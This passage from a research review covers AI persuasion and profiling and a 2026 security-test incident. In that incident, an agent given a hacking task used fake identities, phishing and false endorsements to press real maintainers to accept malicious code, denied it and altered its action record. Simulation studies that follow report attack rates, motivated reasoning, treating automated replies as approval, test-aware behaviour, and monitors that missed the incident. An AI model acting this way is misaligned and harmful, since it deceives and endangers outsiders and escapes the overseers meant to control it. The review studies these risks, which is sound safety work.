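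### Finding out about a particular person

A persuader that needs personal information could try to infer it. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which draws on studies with over 80,000 participants, lists inferring hidden facts about people among the abilities the institute has demonstrated in AI systems. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, says that AI systems beat humans at deception.

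An AI system can also learn about someone without talking to them. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that compiled dossiers on volunteers from sources anyone can search online. It answered intrusive questions about family, relationships and location as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate was that each would take a person 30 hours to compile. In one case, the agent worked out a home address from the initials and number in a family's email domain. In another, it uncovered an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships.

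These details are far more specific than age and party membership, which added very little in the political experiments. A fraudster who knows about a hidden relative can invent a believable emergency, and one who knows about an affair can threaten to reveal it, though that is coercion more than manipulation. Paleka and colleagues measured how much the agent could find out, but did not test whether it could use the information to influence anyone.

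Personal information may also change how people use a model over time, an effect that a study of a single conversation about politics would miss. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 participants asked a model for advice every day for five days. Those whose model remembered earlier conversations, or had their survey answers, sought advice and shared information differently from the others.

### Where a model of the individual helps

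General knowledge of people and a large supply of apparent facts seem to be enough to move average opinion in an open conversation. Relationship-building may be similar. Gausen reports that a moderate degree of relationship-seeking produced the strongest attachment to an AI, and a developer could use that setting for every user.

Information about individuals could be more useful for deciding whom to approach. Costello and colleagues estimated how much different people's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether they heard arguments for it or against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, frequent users were harder to persuade, and political views had no reliable link to persuadability. A persuader with time for only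 some of these people would gain a lot by choosing the most persuadable, even if it told them all the same thing.

The individual also matters when a tactic that works on one person backfires with another, as was true for the program in MindGames and for the chatbot trained on approval that gave bad advice only to susceptible users. Knowing how people respond on average is also little help to an agent that needs to persuade one particular person. For example, the AI Security Institute reports that during a security test in summer 2026, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

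## Reports of agents with technical tasks that dealt with people

The model that tried to get malicious code past a maintainer was being tested on hacking skill, and nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. This case shows that an agent with a technical objective can still try to manipulate people. It can't show how common such attempts are, because nobody planned it as an experiment and the testers learned of it only from a security alert.

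### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The agent works alone over many steps to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

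In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent chose a public software project unrelated to the test and tried to add malicious code to it. The project's maintainers had to approve any change, so the agent researched them and pressed them for approval under fake identities it had created. It also sent deceptive emails. When another user publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, altered the record of its actions and posted a false endorsement from a second account. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, AISI noted that the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed shortly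 before did not involve deceiving people.

The attempt failed. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI found no resulting harm but judged that it was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being vigilant. One refusal by a wary programmer is much weaker evidence of how persuasive such a model is than the experiments with thousands of participants are.

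Agents in separate runs also found one another. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed the instructions. It correctly anticipated that its readers would share its goal, which is easier to infer than what a stranger wants.

AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well.

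Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused outside cyber-security tests of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents. OpenAI responded that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

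### What the agent knew about people

Some of the agent's actions depended on what readers would conclude from them. Willison (2026), a blogger, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning in which it planned when to post the false endorsement "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Planning to give people a particular false belief is level 3 on the five-level scale. The agent reached that level while pursuing another goal, whereas most models in the earlier studies reached it, if at all, when asked about a character's beliefs.

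A smaller model wrote the summary, so it is not a direct record of the agent's reasoning. At one point the smaller model appears to have refused to continue, writing that it would not help with social engineering. The agent may also have used a familiar tactic. People have written a great deal about fake endorsements, so a model could use one without working out what these particular readers believed.

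The agent had a poor understanding of the individual developers. It apparently chose their project because it mistakenly thought the project was connected to the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, at one point in its reasoning, the agent favoured the view that "GitHub", the site hosting the project, "is genuinely real". It still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. So it tried to manipulate them using general knowledge of how people judge code, while being wrong about who they were.

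The ability must have come from some earlier stage of training. Mythos 5 had gained the knowledge of people that language models get from pretraining, and had then gone through several kinds of further training. We can't tell from the incident how much each contributed. The challenge was an instruction in a prompt, not a training reward, so this is weak evidence about what an agent would learn about people from a simple reward alone.

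The incident is better evidence about how opportunity affects what an agent does. On a sealed network, the same goal would have been a narrow technical task. With access to the open internet, the task also included dealing with people whose cooperation looked like a way to reach the data.

### Repeating the attempt in simulation

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the incident was a fluke by placing OpenAI models in simulated versions of the situation. Each run began with notes describing earlier failed attempts at a security challenge. Another language model simulated the computers, websites and maintainers, so no real person was at risk.

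Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, extended the test to eight models and 100 scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
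| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

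GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 5.5 also scored zero, but it mostly gave the limits of the task or the harm as its reason.

Some deliveries did not involve trying to influence a person. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to influence a human reviewer in only 6%. It often ran out of space for its reasoning before the test ended, so these figures might have been higher in longer runs.

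These percentages don't estimate how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because the model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour, and the researchers had switched off the developers' filters. Anthropic describes a much less targeted search in a September 2026 assessment of its own security incidents. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its tests and training, and found four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, so in most of them the agent probably had no opportunity to do this.

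Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added a one-sentence instruction that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

In the original versions of those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A script always replied that it should carry on and use its best judgement. GPT-6 Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. It had evidently learned that an operator's approval matters, but it could accept a message as approval while believing that no person had sent it.

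### Whether the target was real

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" belonging to the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, it was deceiving what it took to be a fictional character. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by changing what the model knew:

1. They took the incident transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code, and had the model's earlier work condensed into a summary.
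2. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary.
3. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
4. They let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether going on would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

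Most of the other models showed the same kind of gap. Six of seven often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, while the seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). In the studies of shared houses and word games, models could also answer questions about others without acting on the answers.

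One possible explanation is that knowing whether the maintainer was real was useless for the task, since a false endorsement works equally well as a tactic either way. Anthropic found Mythos 5 reasoning much like this in one of the company's own incidents, in which the model uploaded malicious software to a public library. When the model saw signs that it was on the real internet, it noted that its next step would work in either case, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that gave enough weight to avoiding harm would have had a reason to find out whether the situation was real.

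Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

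Mythos 5 also argued from what the exercise's designers would do. In 34% of its answers, it argued that they must have provided a reliable way in, and in 17% that they would never authorise an attack on a stranger. It then inferred that they must have invented the maintainer. This is reasoning about other people's goals, level 2 on the scale, but it assumes the disputed point, that the designers had planned for an attack through the maintainer.

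Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect, on evidence they describe as fairly indirect, that training favoured models whose conclusions let them complete tasks. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from its reinforcement learning, but the examples did not become more frequent as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Biased reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

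### Guessing what the tester wants

A model that suspects it is being tested may also consider the person who set the test. Researchers call signs that a model recognises a test evaluation awareness. These studies have to distinguish it from simulation awareness, which is recognising that the surroundings are artificial. A model can detect a fake website from technical errors without considering anyone's intentions, but if it concludes that the researchers want to see whether it will attack an outsider, it is attributing a goal to them.

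Believing that a maintainer is simulated can make an attack seem harmless, while suspecting a test of good conduct can give a model a reason to behave. Järviniemi and colleagues measured both beliefs by reading the models' reasoning. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack if it believed the consequences were real.

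Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of how it would choose to behave, in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified this purpose 45% of the time. An open question can prompt an idea the model didn't have while working, so the 45% figure doesn't show that it knew the purpose during the runs.

Newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test. Opus 5.5's zero in the table, for example, could reflect either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that the earlier Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29%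 of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. Those tests were different, so the 29% and the 2% for Mythos 5 can't be read as a trend.

Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal working traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. So if a model states that its surroundings are simulated, that is only weak evidence that they are, or that the model has worked out what anyone intends.

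A stronger test would change only what the model believes about its audience. Anthropic did something close to this when it questioned Mythos 5 about its incident. The model was more likely to admit that its actions might have done harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that it adjusted its answers to its expected readers, although its answers were generally inconsistent.

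It is harder to judge whether reinforcement learning on narrow tasks increases evaluation awareness. Simulation awareness rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, but successive models can differ in pretraining and general ability as well as in reinforcement learning. Researchers could separate these causes by giving the same test to one model at several points during its reinforcement learning, much as Anthropic did for biased reasoning. They could also compare training on mathematics and code alone with training that includes tests of conduct, since a model might learn to recognise such tests by practising on them.
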